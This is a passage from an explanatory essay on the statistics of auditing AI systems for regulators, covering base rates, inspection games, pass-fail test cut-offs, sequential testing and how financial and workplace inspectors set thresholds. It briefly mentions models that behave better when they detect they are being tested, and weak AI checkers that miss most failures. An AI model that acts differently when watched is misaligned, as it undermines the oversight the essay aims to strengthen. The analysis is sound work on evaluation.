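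Dividing 17 by 32 doesn't give a base rate, because nobody had ruled on the potential violations and one company could account for several. The 32 companies weren't a random sample either. Timko and Schmidt explain in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the names came from publications by Cornell University and the American Civil Liberties Union, which had identified companies with published audits. A company that had ignored the law completely couldn't have been among them. Companies that publish their audits may also have better results than those that don't. In a companion study to *Null Compliance*, auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it.

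The Comptroller's figures are better evidence about the agency's sensitivity. If all 17 problems were real and included the one the agency had found, its reviewers caught about 6% of them. Complaints were unlikely to reveal the rest, because 75% of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's hotline never reached the agency. The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread noncompliance, but with such weak detection it would have seen little even if noncompliance had been common. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes the same point about AI models that check other AI systems' work. When the checker misses most failures, a flag rate near zero reveals almost nothing about the true failure rate.

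The closest equivalent for AI developers is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), in which Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight voluntary commitments from 2023, divided into 30 yes-or-no indicators. The average score was 53%, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. The average for protecting model weights, the trained parameters a thief would need to copy a model, was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

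A zero meant that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had kept that part of its promise. But most of the commitments didn't require companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reason to keep its security arrangements private. Some of the companies also do little model development, so a promise about protecting weights hardly applies to them. The favourable scores could be wrong too, since the researchers relied only on the companies' own disclosures. The true share of broken promises could therefore be higher or lower than 47%, and breaking a voluntary promise isn't the same as breaking a law.

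### Estimating a base rate

A regulator with inspection powers could better estimate how common violations are by auditing some companies at random. Complaints help it find violators, but they can't show how common violations are across all companies. Suppose 50 of 1,000 regulated companies break a rule, and complaints name 40 companies, half of them guilty. A regulator that investigated only those 40 would find a violation rate of 50%, ten times the true rate of 5%. Among the 960 companies that nobody complained about, the rate is about 3%.

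The regulator needs both figures, because a finding should be judged against the base rate for cases that arose in the same way. If an audit has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate, 89% of its accusations would be true among the companies named in complaints, but only 21% among the rest. So an audit that is good enough to follow up a complaint may be far too unreliable for routine checks.

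The random sample has to include companies that say the rule doesn't apply to them, and the auditor needs the power to test that claim. Otherwise she would have the same problem as the students in New York.

She also has to correct for her own errors. In the 2,000 audits, she flagged 270 developers, or 13.5%, although only 5% had broken the rule. Call the observed flag rate A. It consists of the violators she caught plus the compliant developers she wrongly flagged:

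A = S × B + F × (1 − B)

Solving for B gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct survey results for errors in a medical test:

B = (A − F) / (S − F)

In the example, this is (0.135 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10), or 5%, which matches the true rate. The correction is sometimes tiny. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) applied it to a classifier that looks for security vulnerabilities in add-ons for AI agents, with a sensitivity of 82.5% and a false-positive rate of 5.8%. The estimate moved only from 26.1% to 26.5%, because the missed vulnerabilities and false alarms nearly cancelled out. When violations are rare, false alarms outnumber missed violations and the correction is much larger.

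*The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* points out that the estimator's formula divides by zero if an audit flags violators and compliant developers equally often. *A Priori Determination of the Pretest Probability* (2024) notes that the estimate turns negative when the observed flag rate is below the false-positive rate, which can easily happen by chance in a small sample.

A small error in the assumed false-positive rate can also change the estimated base rate a lot. Suppose the auditor sees the same 13.5% flag rate but isn't sure that her false-positive rate is 10%. If it is really 8%, the base rate is 7.6%. If it is 12%, the base rate is 2.2%. To measure the false-positive rate precisely, she would have to run the audit on many developers she already knows are compliant. A 2020 survey of Covid antibodies in Santa Clara County, California, which found 50 positive results,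 had this difficulty. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence Based on a Test with Unknown Specificity* (2020) recalculated the infection rate using 371 samples to estimate how often the test gave false positives. All but one of the methods it compared produced a range that included zero, so by those methods every positive result could have been false. No AI auditor has 371 frontier developers to test, though she might have that many documents or model releases.

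When an industry has only a few developers, a regulator should state the base rate as a range. Suppose it audits all twelve developers in an industry, makes no mistakes and finds no violations. It knows this year's rate exactly but still has to estimate next year's. If each developer had a 22% chance of breaking the rule each year, all twelve would comply about one year in twenty, so the clean result doesn't rule out a rate that high.

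Audit errors widen the range further. According to *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification*, Rogan and Gladen's own confidence interval method performs poorly, and several alternatives treat the test's error rates as known. A Bayesian estimate accounts for uncertainty in the error rates by starting with plausible ranges for the base rate and both error rates, then updating all three as results come in. With a dozen developers, the estimate will depend heavily on the starting ranges, so the regulator should publish them.

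A wide range of estimates for the base rate can still be informative. If the base rate is between 2% and 22%, and an audit has 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate, between 62% and 96% of its accusations are true. That may justify a closer look at a developer, but 62% is too low to justify a large fine.

### Why the base rate responds to enforcement

Developers may well behave differently if they hear that a regulator has bought a better test, whereas a disease doesn't become rarer because a doctor has bought one. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing. The truth is already fixed when an ordinary statistical test begins, but in an inspection game the inspected party decides whether to break the rule, knowing that an inspector may come, and the inspector must choose where to spend limited resources.

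The simplest version has one developer and one regulator. Suppose breaking a rule saves the developer $10 million and the fine is $40 million. The regulator pays $1 million for an audit and values catching a violation at $20 million. For now, the audits make no mistakes.

If the regulator never audits, the developer will break the rule. If the developer always breaks the rule, the regulator will always audit, and the developer will then do better by complying. Once the developer always complies, the regulator has no reason to spend money on audits. The only stable outcome is for each side to act unpredictably, at a rate that leaves the other with nothing to gain from changing its behaviour:

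- The regulator audits 25% of the time, because 25% of $40 million equals the $10 million that the developer would save.
- The developer breaks the rule 5% of the time, because 5% of $20 million equals the $1 million that an audit costs.

The base rate therefore depends on the regulator's costs and rewards, not on the size of the fine. Doubling the fine to $80 million halves the number of audits but leaves violations at 5%. Halving the cost of an audit reduces violations to 2.5%. If audits catch only 80% of the violators they examine, the base rate rises to 6.25%, because audits that miss some violators are worthwhile only when violations are more common.

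The inspection game predicts that larger fines don't reduce violations, which many people find hard to believe. Ishikawa and Fontanari (2025), in *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game*, simulated limited numbers of citizens and inspectors who copy their more successful peers. Chance fluctuations eventually eliminated one strategy or the other, and crime was more likely to die out when penalties were high or barely above the gain from the crime than when they were in between. This result may not apply to a dozen AI developers, which take legal advice and don't choose their strategies by copying a random competitor. Laboratory experiments are more direct evidence. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reports that in such experiments higher penalties reduce inspection, as the theory predicts, but offenders respond to penalties more than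 it predicts. A regulator shouldn't use the model to calculate a base rate of violations, but it should expect that rate to change when it changes its policy.

Estimates can therefore go out of date quickly. The Comptroller's audit of New York covered July 2023 to June 2025. According to *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), by another law firm, WilmerHale, the city agency had a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research and analytics division by November 2026, and algorithmic decision-making was among its priorities. If the agency now finds more violations, that could be because it is looking harder, even if employers are complying more. Only random audits with known error rates could separate the two effects.

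Successful enforcement makes each accusation less reliable. Suppose a regulator reduces the rate of noncompliance from 20% to 5% while using the same audit, which has 80% sensitivity and a 10% false-positive rate. The share of its accusations that are true falls from 67% to 30%.

Avenhaus and his co-authors also consider an inspector who commits to a policy announced in advance. In the example, a regulator that promised to audit 26% of the time would make the expected fine $10.4 million, slightly more than the developer could save by violating. A calculating developer would comply, leaving only accidental violations. But the regulator would be paying to audit companies it expected to find innocent, and even a low false-positive rate could make most of its accusations wrong. If 0.5% of developers were in violation, an audit with 80% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be wrong in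 71% of its accusations. The regulator would therefore need a second, independent test before it punished anyone.

### Judging a company by its industry's record

Fining a company partly because its competitors cheat seems unfair, even when there is evidence against the company itself. Suppose auditors find identical evidence against two developers, with a likelihood ratio of 80. The first works in an industry where 5% of developers break the rule, so the probability that it broke the rule is 81%. The second works in an industry where 30% do, so the probability is 97%. With a threshold of 90%, the regulator would punish only the second developer, even though the two differ only in how their competitors behaved.

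It also isn't obvious which companies count as the industry. A hiring-software company could belong with AI developers, with business software firms or with companies that sell to New York employers. Each group may have a different record, so whoever chooses the group can influence the verdict. Punishing the developer for its competitors' record also gives it no extra reason to comply, because it can't improve their behaviour.

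But leaving out the base rate can be even less fair. Someone who concludes from the same evidence that the developer is 99% likely to be guilty has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that half of all developers break the rule. Where violations are rare, that assumption puts the accused at a much greater disadvantage than the industry's real record would. Accounting for a low base rate usually protects honest companies.

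A regulator can get most of this protection without citing competitors' behaviour as evidence against anyone. Before any audit begins, it can use the base rate to set the highest false-positive rate it will accept from auditors, and then judge each developer on the evidence about that developer. It could also tighten the standard when the base rate is low but not relax it when the base rate is high. For example, it might require a false-positive rate of 0.2% everywhere, which is the limit for a 5% base rate. In an industry where 30% of developers break the rule, this would miss some violators that a 1.8% limit would have caught. Missing them is acceptable when the audit can lead to a fine, but perhaps not when it informs a decision about a release.

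A developer's own record is a fairer starting point than its industry's, because the developer controls it. A company with three confirmed violations has little reason to object if the regulator considers a fourth more likely. But new developers have no record, and established ones may have had only a few audits, so the regulator will often have to use the industry's rate when it designs its tests.

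## How many tests a finding needs and what to do with inconclusive results

When a rule limits how often a model may fail, an auditor can choose her false-positive rate before testing. Suppose the limit is 5% and she plans 400 independent pass-or-fail trials. A model exactly at the limit would fail 20 on average, but chance could easily make it 15 or 25. She therefore needs two cut-offs, one that such a model's failure count rarely falls below and one that it rarely exceeds.

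If the true failure rate is p, the chance of exactly k failures in n trials is

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k trials fail. Suppose the auditor accepts a 2.5% chance of error in each direction. At a true rate of 5%, the chance of 11 or fewer failures is 1.9%, and the chance of 12 or fewer is 3.6%. So 11 is the highest count that supports a finding of compliance, the same cut-off that deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, uses for these figures. At the other end, the chance of 30 or more failures is 1.9% and the chance of 29 or more is 3.1%, so a finding of violation needs at least 30. A count from 12 to 29 is inconclusive.

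Exact (Clopper–Pearson) confidence bounds give the same answer. A model that fails 11 trials has an observed rate of 2.75%. Its upper bound is 4.9%, the true rate at which 11 or fewer failures would occur only 2.5% of the time. With 12 failures, the upper bound rises to 5.2%, above the limit. The lower bound is above the limit with 30 failures, at 5.1%, but below it with 29, at 4.9%.

The table shows how often models with different true rates would end up in each zone.

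| True failure rate | Supports compliance | Inconclusive | Supports a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 89% | 11% | under 0.1% |
| 3% | 46% | 54% | under 0.1% |
| 4% | 12% | 88% | 0.1% |
| 5% | 1.9% | 96.2% | 1.9% |
| 6% | 0.2% | 87% | 13% |
| 8% | under 0.1% | 33% | 67% |
| 10% | under 0.1% | 4% | 96% |

A model that fails 4% of the time complies with the rule, but only about one audit in eight would confirm it. *Available Guardrails* (2026) calls the chance of confirming compliance the certificate's availability, and warns that the sample needed for high availability can grow rapidly as the true failure rate approaches the limit. An auditor would need roughly 4,600 trials to give a model with a 4% failure rate a 90% chance of passing, but only a little over 400 for a model with a 2% rate.

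### Who bears the uncertainty

Suppose the model fails 20 of the 400 trials. From the same data, an auditor who presumes compliance will report that she found no violation, while one who presumes a violation will report that the developer hasn't shown compliance. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) treat the starting assumption of a statistical test as the counterpart of a legal presumption, so choosing that assumption also decides who has the burden of proof.

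The legal presumption also affects who wants more testing. Suppose a developer allows only 50 trials. The auditor would need 7 failures to show a violation of the 5% limit, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% would produce fewer than 7 in 77% of audits. A developer that the law presumes compliant therefore gains by restricting access. Under the opposite presumption, 50 trials can't clear any developer, because a model exactly at the limit would have no failures 7.7% of the time. The developer would need at least 72 trials with no failures, so it has a reason to allow more testing.

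Cen and Alur find this ambiguity in New York's hiring law, which they say requires a "statistically significant" audit without specifying the starting assumption. A significant result can reject the starting assumption but can't confirm it. If the auditor assumes that a hiring tool is fair, and it is, more data won't produce the significant result that the law requires.

### What a clean result is worth

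Some harms are so rare that the auditor may see no failures. Kaur calculates that a model which gives a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 has a 59% chance of giving no harmful answers to 520 prompts. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts.

Kaur measures how far a clean result should change the auditor's mind by comparing a model with a given harm rate to one with half that rate. If the rates are 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000, a clean run of 520 prompts has a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An auditor who initially thought the model being tested was equally likely to be either one would still see a 44% chance that it was the worse one.

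| Harm rate | Chance that 520 prompts miss it | Prompts to cut that chance below 5% | Clean prompts to halve the odds of the worse model | Clean prompts to cut those odds a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 | 138 | 915 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 2,995 | 1,386 | 9,204 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 29,956 | 13,862 | 92,097 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 | 138,629 | 921,028 |

An auditor needs about ten times as many prompts each time the harm becomes ten times rarer. The largest of the eight test suites Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, which by the 5% standard is more than enough for a harm rate of 1 in 100 but too few for 1 in 1,000.

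The last column suits a regulator who considers a missed violation a hundred times as bad as a false accusation and starts from even odds that a model has the higher harm rate. If only 5% of models have the higher rate, the same regulator needs about 330 clean prompts at 1 in 100 instead of 915, because a model is likely to be the safer kind even before testing.

One harmful answer doesn't necessarily point to the worse model. If the worse model gives harmful answers at a rate of 1 in 100, it should produce about five in 520 prompts, so a single one is evidence for the safer model. If its rate is 1 in 1,000, a single harmful answer favours the worse model by 1.5 to 1 and a clean run favours the safer one by 1.3 to 1, so neither result should change anyone's mind much.

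Kaur acknowledges that the harm rates are assumptions, since published estimates for frontier models are sparse. Testers who adapt their prompts to the model might need fewer attempts than the table implies, and Kaur considers how well they can find rare harms the most important open question. The test prompts may also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But those queries came from ordinary use, so the comparison can't show how closely the benchmarks resemble real attacks. A clean result puts no limit on the harm rate after release unless there is some reason to think the test prompts resemble what users will send.

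Kaur takes 100,000 independent prompts as a practical ceiling, but a developer with its own traffic can test more. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took the openings of real ChatGPT conversations, had an unreleased model write the next reply, and used another model to grade it. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases, and aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour as rare as 0.003%. Their forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the rate after release, but one was too low by a factor of 21, mostly because the simulation didn't reproduce real conditions closely enough. A confidence bound based only on the number of trials doesn't account for such errors, which can be far larger than the sampling error in large samples.

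### Similar prompts count for less

The calculations so far assume that trials are independent. Auditors often break this assumption by writing a few dozen scenarios and rewording each one several times, because a model that fails one version will probably fail the others. Kaur counts a hundred prompts as a single trial when an expert adapts each one to the last reply.

The usual correction is the design effect, the factor by which clustering increases the variance of an estimate:

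design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each family and ρ is the correlation between results within a family. Suppose the auditor's 400 prompts consist of 40 families of 10, with a correlation of 0.1. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, so her 400 prompts carry about as much information as 211 independent ones. The confidence interval widens by a factor equal to the square root of the design effect (*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, 2026), which makes it 38% wider here.

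If she ignores this and keeps her cut-offs of 11 and 30, she will make more mistakes than she planned. On a standard model of clustered data, a developer exactly at the limit would have a 6 or 7% chance of reaching 30 failures, instead of 1.9%. The chance of wrongly passing a developer also rises to about 6 or 7%. To get as much information as she expected, she could run about 760 prompts of the same design or write 400 unrelated ones.

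Correlations between answers to the same prompt can be well above 0.1. *Who Gets Named* (2026) put 120 prompts to four models, five times each, and measured a correlation of 0.26. The resulting design effect was 5.9, so the 2,400 responses carried only as much information as 407 independent ones. Repeating the same prompt soon adds little information. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) studied models' repeated ratings of the same item. Ten ratings from the most self-consistent model were equivalent to 1.12 independent ones, and twenty would have added hardly anything more.

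*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) adapts clustered standard errors, a correction from the social sciences. Evaluators can apply it without assuming the same correlation for every family of prompts, but only if they record which prompts belong together. Kaur found that almost no developer publishes enough to check. For example, the model card for Claude 2 reports harmful results for 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and didn't report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. A reader can estimate the share of prompts that produce harmful results but not the share of responses that are harmful, which would better reflect what users receive.

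### Fixing the limit before the test

Someone also has to choose the 5%, and the timing of that choice matters. *AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026) tested 28 models on 142 questions about Australian clinical rules. Under the plan, written before any model ran, the leading model would fail if its whole confidence interval lay below 90% accuracy and pass if the whole interval lay above. If the interval included 90%, the plan called for more questions. Epstein later raised the threshold to 95%, after seeing results, and disclosed the change. The clinical reason was respectable, since one wrong answer in ten is a lot when the answer decides a patient's subsidy or vaccine. But if a regulator did the same to a company, the company could reasonably suspect that the regulator had chosen the threshold to get the verdict it wanted.

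Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, propose separating the two decisions to prevent this. In the first stage, a public authority sets an acceptable failure probability and describes the inputs to which it applies. They consider this a value judgement, like setting a speed limit, which engineers can't derive from the system and developers shouldn't make for themselves. In the second stage, the developer tests the system and computes an upper bound on its failure rate. The system passes only if the bound is no higher than the published limit. Anyone can repeat the test against the same limit, so a certificate can be shown to be wrong, unlike risk-management paperwork.

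For the second stage, Levy and Perl rely on an existing method called RoMA, which needs no access to the model's internals. It works as follows:

1. RoMA takes an input that the model classifies correctly and makes many slightly altered copies, such as a photograph with added glare.
2. For each copy, it records how confident the model was in its highest-ranked wrong answer.
3. It checks whether those scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to transform them if they don't.
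4. From the fitted curve, it calculates how often a wrong answer would become confident enough to count as a failure.

An extension called gRoMA repeats this for many inputs, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error.

RoMA's weakest part is its assumption that scores follow a bell curve. This lets it estimate the chance of failures too rare to appear in the sample, so the result depends most on the assumption when there is least data to check it. Levy and Perl report that language models' scores often fail the normality check when the alterations are random typing errors. In one such case, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the exact answer. An error of that size would be excellent for a 5% limit, but it is 1.7 million times the one-in-a-billion limit that Levy and Perl borrow from aviation for their example of an automatic braking system.

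When the check fails, Levy and Perl would either count every possible case, which is impractical for large models, or narrow the range of inputs until the scores pass, for instance by testing substitutions of similar meaning instead of typing errors. Narrowing makes the calculation valid but changes what it measures, and a developer could use it to exclude the inputs on which its model does badly. Any narrowing should therefore require the authority's approval, and the certificate should list what was excluded. RoMA also leaves out deliberate attacks, so it can't test a rule about how often a model complies with malicious requests.

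The margin for sampling error causes the opposite problem. It comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any distribution of scores but is very conservative, as Levy and Perl acknowledge. With 400 trials and a 2.5% error allowance, the margin is 6.8 percentage points, so even a model with no failures would not pass under a 5% limit. The exact binomial bound allows up to 11 failures under the same limit.

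Neither bound is practical for a failure rate of one in a billion. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses the rule that n trials without a failure put the true rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a direct test would need three billion clean trials. Hoeffding's inequality at 99% confidence would need about 2.3 billion billion. Levy and Perl use the braking system as an illustration and don't report certifying a real one. But their first stage doesn't depend on their second, so a regulator can publish a limit of 5% in advance and use the ordinary binomial test.

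### More tests

In the current version of Epstein's benchmark, the leading model, GPT-6 Astra Pro, answered 127 of 137 scored questions correctly, or 92.7%. The confidence interval runs from 87.1% to 96.0%, so the result is inconclusive at either threshold. If the model kept scoring 92.7%, it would take about 350 questions in total to show that it falls short of 95%.

When tests are inexpensive, an auditor can follow an inconclusive result with more testing, but she can't simply keep going until she gets an answer. If a developer exactly at the 5% limit can demand a fresh audit of 400 trials whenever it fails to pass, its chance of passing at least once rises from 1.9% on the first attempt to about 17% over ten. Repeating audits likewise raises the chance of finding a violation for an auditor who wants one. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and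 colleagues, 2026) notes that someone who checks an ordinary significance test after every observation is certain to get a significant result eventually, even when nothing is wrong.

Splitting the error allowance between audits reduces the risk of a wrong pass but makes acceptable models less likely to pass. In deVadoss's simulations of 24 successive audits, at least one wrong pass occurred in 23% of sequences when each audit started afresh. Halving the allowance at every new audit cut this to 1%, but acceptable models then passed only 21% of the time.

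A better method is a test designed for continuous checking, which Zhou and colleagues describe as betting. The auditor starts with $1 and bets on each trial that the model is worse than the limit. If the model complies, no betting strategy can make money on average, and the chance that she ever turns $1 into $40 is at most 1 in 40, or 2.5%. She can therefore check the results after every trial and report a violation as soon as she has $40. A second set of bets, against the claim that the model violates the rule, can support a finding of compliance.

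To test the 5% limit against a suspected rate of 8%, she would multiply her money by 0.08/0.05, or 1.6, after each failure and by 0.92/0.95, or about 0.97, after each success. After 400 trials she would need 33 failures to have at least $40, compared with 30 in the fixed test. She needs three more because this test lets her stop whenever the evidence is strong enough.

Testing can also stop once an estimate is precise enough, which is useful for measurement but doesn't settle compliance. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine validation runs, it cut the planned trials by 57% to 97% without changing the overall conclusions. When a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, the tool requires much more precision before it stops, so that it doesn't miss a rare but dangerous ability. Its default target is an interval five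 percentage points wide. An estimate of 5%, give or take 2.5 points, would meet that target and still be inconclusive against a 5% limit.

More trials also can't correct scoring mistakes. If two of the answers Epstein marked correct for the leading model were wrong, its interval would fall entirely below 95% and the verdict would change from undecided to failed. Before paying for hundreds of new questions, an auditor should have someone else check the existing answers. She should also set a maximum number of trials in advance, because a model very close to the limit could stay inconclusive almost indefinitely.

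### Temporary conditions

If the auditor reaches that maximum without an answer, the regulator could allow the model to operate for a fixed period under restrictions. deVadoss compares this with accelerated drug approval, which regulators can withdraw if later studies fail to confirm the benefit. In deVadoss's proposal, a finding of compliance covers one frozen version of a system, in a stated range of uses, until a stated date. If monitoring raises an alarm or the date passes, a fallback, such as human staff, replaces the system.

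The regulator can collect the missing evidence during the restricted period, since each use that an independent reviewer samples and checks counts as another trial. Sampling real use also reduces the risk that the model behaves better because it detects that it is being tested. This option is unsuitable when one failure could be catastrophic, because the public would bear the risk while the regulator collected data.

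Restrictions can also do harm that incident reports don't show, so a regulator that counts only failures may judge a restriction a success when it does more harm than good. In one of deVadoss's simulations, a system's failure rate jumped from 2% to 20%, and switching to the fallback after an alarm cut the average number of failures from 220 to 41. But if using the fallback for a single task did more than about a fifth as much harm as one failure, the switch did more harm than it prevented.

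### A default for one side

The last option is to decide in advance whether inconclusive results count for or against the developer. This changes the limit in practice. If they count as compliance, a model with a true rate of 6% avoids a finding of violation 87% of the time, and one at 8% avoids it a third of the time. If they count against the developer, a model at 4% fails to qualify 88% of the time, so a prudent developer will aim for 2% or less. Inspectors in other fields often deliberately set a margin between the stated limit and the one applied in practice, which they call a guard band.

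An inconclusive result should normally count against the side that bears the burden of proof. This favours the developer when the sanction is a fine, and possibly the regulator when a release could do irreversible harm. With 400 trials, counting inconclusive results against the developer would in effect replace the published 5% limit with a much stricter one that nobody had debated. The regulator should therefore either require several thousand trials or openly set the stricter limit.

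Whatever the default, the auditor should report the number of failures as well as the verdict, because inconclusive results can differ widely in the evidence they provide. Suppose past audits show that compliant models usually fail about 3% of trials and violators about 8%. Fifteen failures in 400 would then favour compliance by about 290 to 1, and 25 would favour a violation by about 107 to 1, although both counts fall in the inconclusive zone. If violators are usually only just over the limit, the same counts are much weaker evidence. A regulator with good records of past audits could therefore settle many inconclusive cases using the likelihood ratio and its published weights for false accusations and missed violations, and keep the default for cases near the middle of the zone.

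## How established inspection regimes set their thresholds

Like AI auditors, financial auditors, workplace inspectors, measurement laboratories and nuclear inspectors have to act on samples and imperfect measurements. They all have written rules for this, but the rules allow very different error rates. Much of the difference comes from whether a finding leads to a penalty or only to more checking.

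### Financial auditing

An auditor of a large company can't examine every transaction, so she examines a sample. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of public companies, sets the rules for sampling in *AS 2315*. The standard distinguishes two mistakes. Incorrect acceptance means concluding from a sample that an account has no material misstatement (an error large enough to matter to investors) when it does have one. Incorrect rejection means concluding that a sound account is materially misstated. In an AI audit, incorrect acceptance corresponds to a missed violation and incorrect rejection to a false accusation.

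Before sampling an account, the auditor sets a monetary limit called the tolerable misstatement. This is the largest error the account could contain without making the company's financial statements materially wrong once errors elsewhere are added. In the PCAOB's example, an account of $1 million has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If the errors in the sample, scaled up to the whole account, come to $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably sure that the true figure is below the limit. If they come to nearly $50,000, she can't be, even though the estimate is below the limit, because the true figure could easily exceed it.

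The PCAOB treats incorrect acceptance of an account as a more serious mistake than incorrect rejection, because an auditor who accepts an account stops examining it and nothing later in the audit is likely to correct the mistake. An auditor who wrongly rejects an account does more work on it, and the extra evidence would ordinarily lead her to the right answer, so the mistake mainly wastes time. This reasoning holds only while a rejection is provisional, and it would fail if the auditor's first suspicion led straight to a fine.

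Auditors also test a company's controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every payment. Suppose the auditor will rely on that control only if managers skip the approval for less than 5% of payments. If the true rate is 5%, the chance that a sample of n payments contains no skipped approvals is 0.95^n. To keep that chance at or below 5%, she needs:

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = 58.4

An auditor who allows a 5% risk of passing a control that fails 5% of the time needs to test 59 payments and find them all properly approved. The PCAOB's example uses a sample of 60. It accepts a sample with no failures, treats two or more as too many, and leaves a single failure to the auditor's judgement. If the true failure rate were 5%, 19% of samples of 60 would contain no more than one failure, so accepting one would nearly quadruple the auditor's allowed risk. To accept one failure and keep the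 risk at 5%, she would need to test 93 payments.

These small samples can make good controls look unreliable. If managers skip only 2% of approvals, well within the limit, a sample of 60 will contain two or more failures 34% of the time. Such evidence is too weak to justify a fine, but it is acceptable when the usual consequence is that the auditor checks the accounts more thoroughly.

The 5% risk isn't the same for every test either. An appendix to the standard gives a formula for how much risk the auditor can accept in a detailed test of an account:

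TD = AR / (IR × CR × AP)

TD is the risk that the detailed test misses a material misstatement, and AR is the risk of missing one that the auditor will accept for the audit of that account as a whole. IR reflects how prone the account is to misstatement. CR is the chance that the company's controls miss a misstatement, and AP is the chance that the auditor's other checks miss it. If AR is 5% and the auditor has nothing else to rely on, IR, CR and AP are all 100% and TD is 5%. If the controls would catch half of misstatements and the other checks would catch 70% of the rest, TD rises to 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or 33%. By the arithmetic of the payments example, 22 clean items are enough at a 33% risk, compared with 59 at 5%. But the formula assumes that the controls, the other checks and the detailed test fail independently, which is doubtful if one dishonest manager runs the controls and also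 prepares the records. The PCAOB offers the formula as a planning aid, not a complete account of the risks.

Under the same standard, an auditor who can't examine a selected payment, for instance because the paperwork has disappeared, should ordinarily count it as a failure of the control and consider what the missing evidence implies about management's honesty. A sample of recorded items, however large, can't show what a company left out of its records.

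### Workplace air

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) limits how much of a harmful substance workers may breathe, usually as an average over eight hours. To check, an inspector typically fits a worker with a small pump that draws air through a filter or tube, and a laboratory measures what the filter or tube caught. OSHA's *Sampling and Analysis* warns that the result will rarely equal the true exposure, because the pump's flow and the laboratory's analysis both add error.

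With each result, the laboratory reports a sampling and analytical error, or SAE. The inspector divides the measured exposure by the legal limit, then subtracts the SAE to get a lower confidence limit and adds it to get an upper one. Both are one-sided 95% limits, which means that each allows a 5% chance of error in one direction. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the upper limit is 1 or less, there is no violation.
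- If the lower limit is above 1, there is a violation.
- If the lower limit is 1 or less and the upper limit is above 1, the inspector records a "possible overexposure".

OSHA's technical manual includes a worked example for carbaryl, an insecticide with a legal limit of 5.0 milligrams per cubic metre of air. The laboratory measured 6.07 milligrams per cubic metre, and the sampling and analytical error (SAE) was 0.23.

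6.07 / 5.0 = 1.21
lower limit: 1.21 − 0.23 = 0.98
upper limit: 1.21 + 0.23 = 1.44

The reading is 21% over the legal limit, but the inspector can't cite the employer for it because, with this method, a single sample has to exceed 6.15 to prove a violation.

The SAE comes from a formula that combines two sources of error:

SAE = 1.645 × √(CV² + 0.05²)

CV is the laboratory's relative error, which it estimates partly by analysing samples with known amounts of the substance. The 0.05 is an assumed 5% error in collecting the air, and 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5% of a bell curve in one tail. An SAE of 0.23 implies a laboratory error of about 13%.

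Two half-shift samples can prove a violation that one full-shift sample couldn't. In the manual's second example, the readings are 6.26 and 5.85, and their average of about 6.06 is slightly lower than the single full-shift reading. But OSHA's formula treats the errors in the two samples as independent, so they partly cancel out and the margin of error shrinks from 0.23 to about 0.20. The lower confidence limit is now 1.01, which is above 1, so there is a violation.

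Several other rules favour the employer. OSHA assumes zero exposure for any time the inspector didn't sample. If a worker breathes 5.5 milligrams per cubic metre all day but the pump runs for only seven of the eight hours, the official average is 4.8, which is legal. If the pump's flow rate differs before and after sampling, using the higher rate gives a lower calculated exposure.

A workplace with exposure exactly at the limit would have at most about a 5% chance of a citation from one carbaryl sample, but a workplace with a true exposure 23% above the limit would avoid a citation about half the time. OSHA partly makes up for this by sampling the workers likely to have the highest exposures, which raises the base rate of violations among those sampled.

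When a result shows only a possible overexposure, the inspector considers taking more samples, depending partly on how serious the hazard is. If she takes no more, or they are also inconclusive, she can tell the employer and the workers' representative that workers may be overexposed but the data can't prove it. This way, workers at least learn about the risk they still bear. She should also encourage the employer to reduce the exposure voluntarily.

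### Guard bands in metrology

OSHA's guard band, the gap between the legal limit and the reading at which it acts, is 1.15 milligrams per cubic metre for a single carbaryl sample. The standard treatment of guard bands is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), a guide from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) known as JCGM 106. It covers any measurable property with a limit, such as the length of a metal block or the amount of mercury in waste water.

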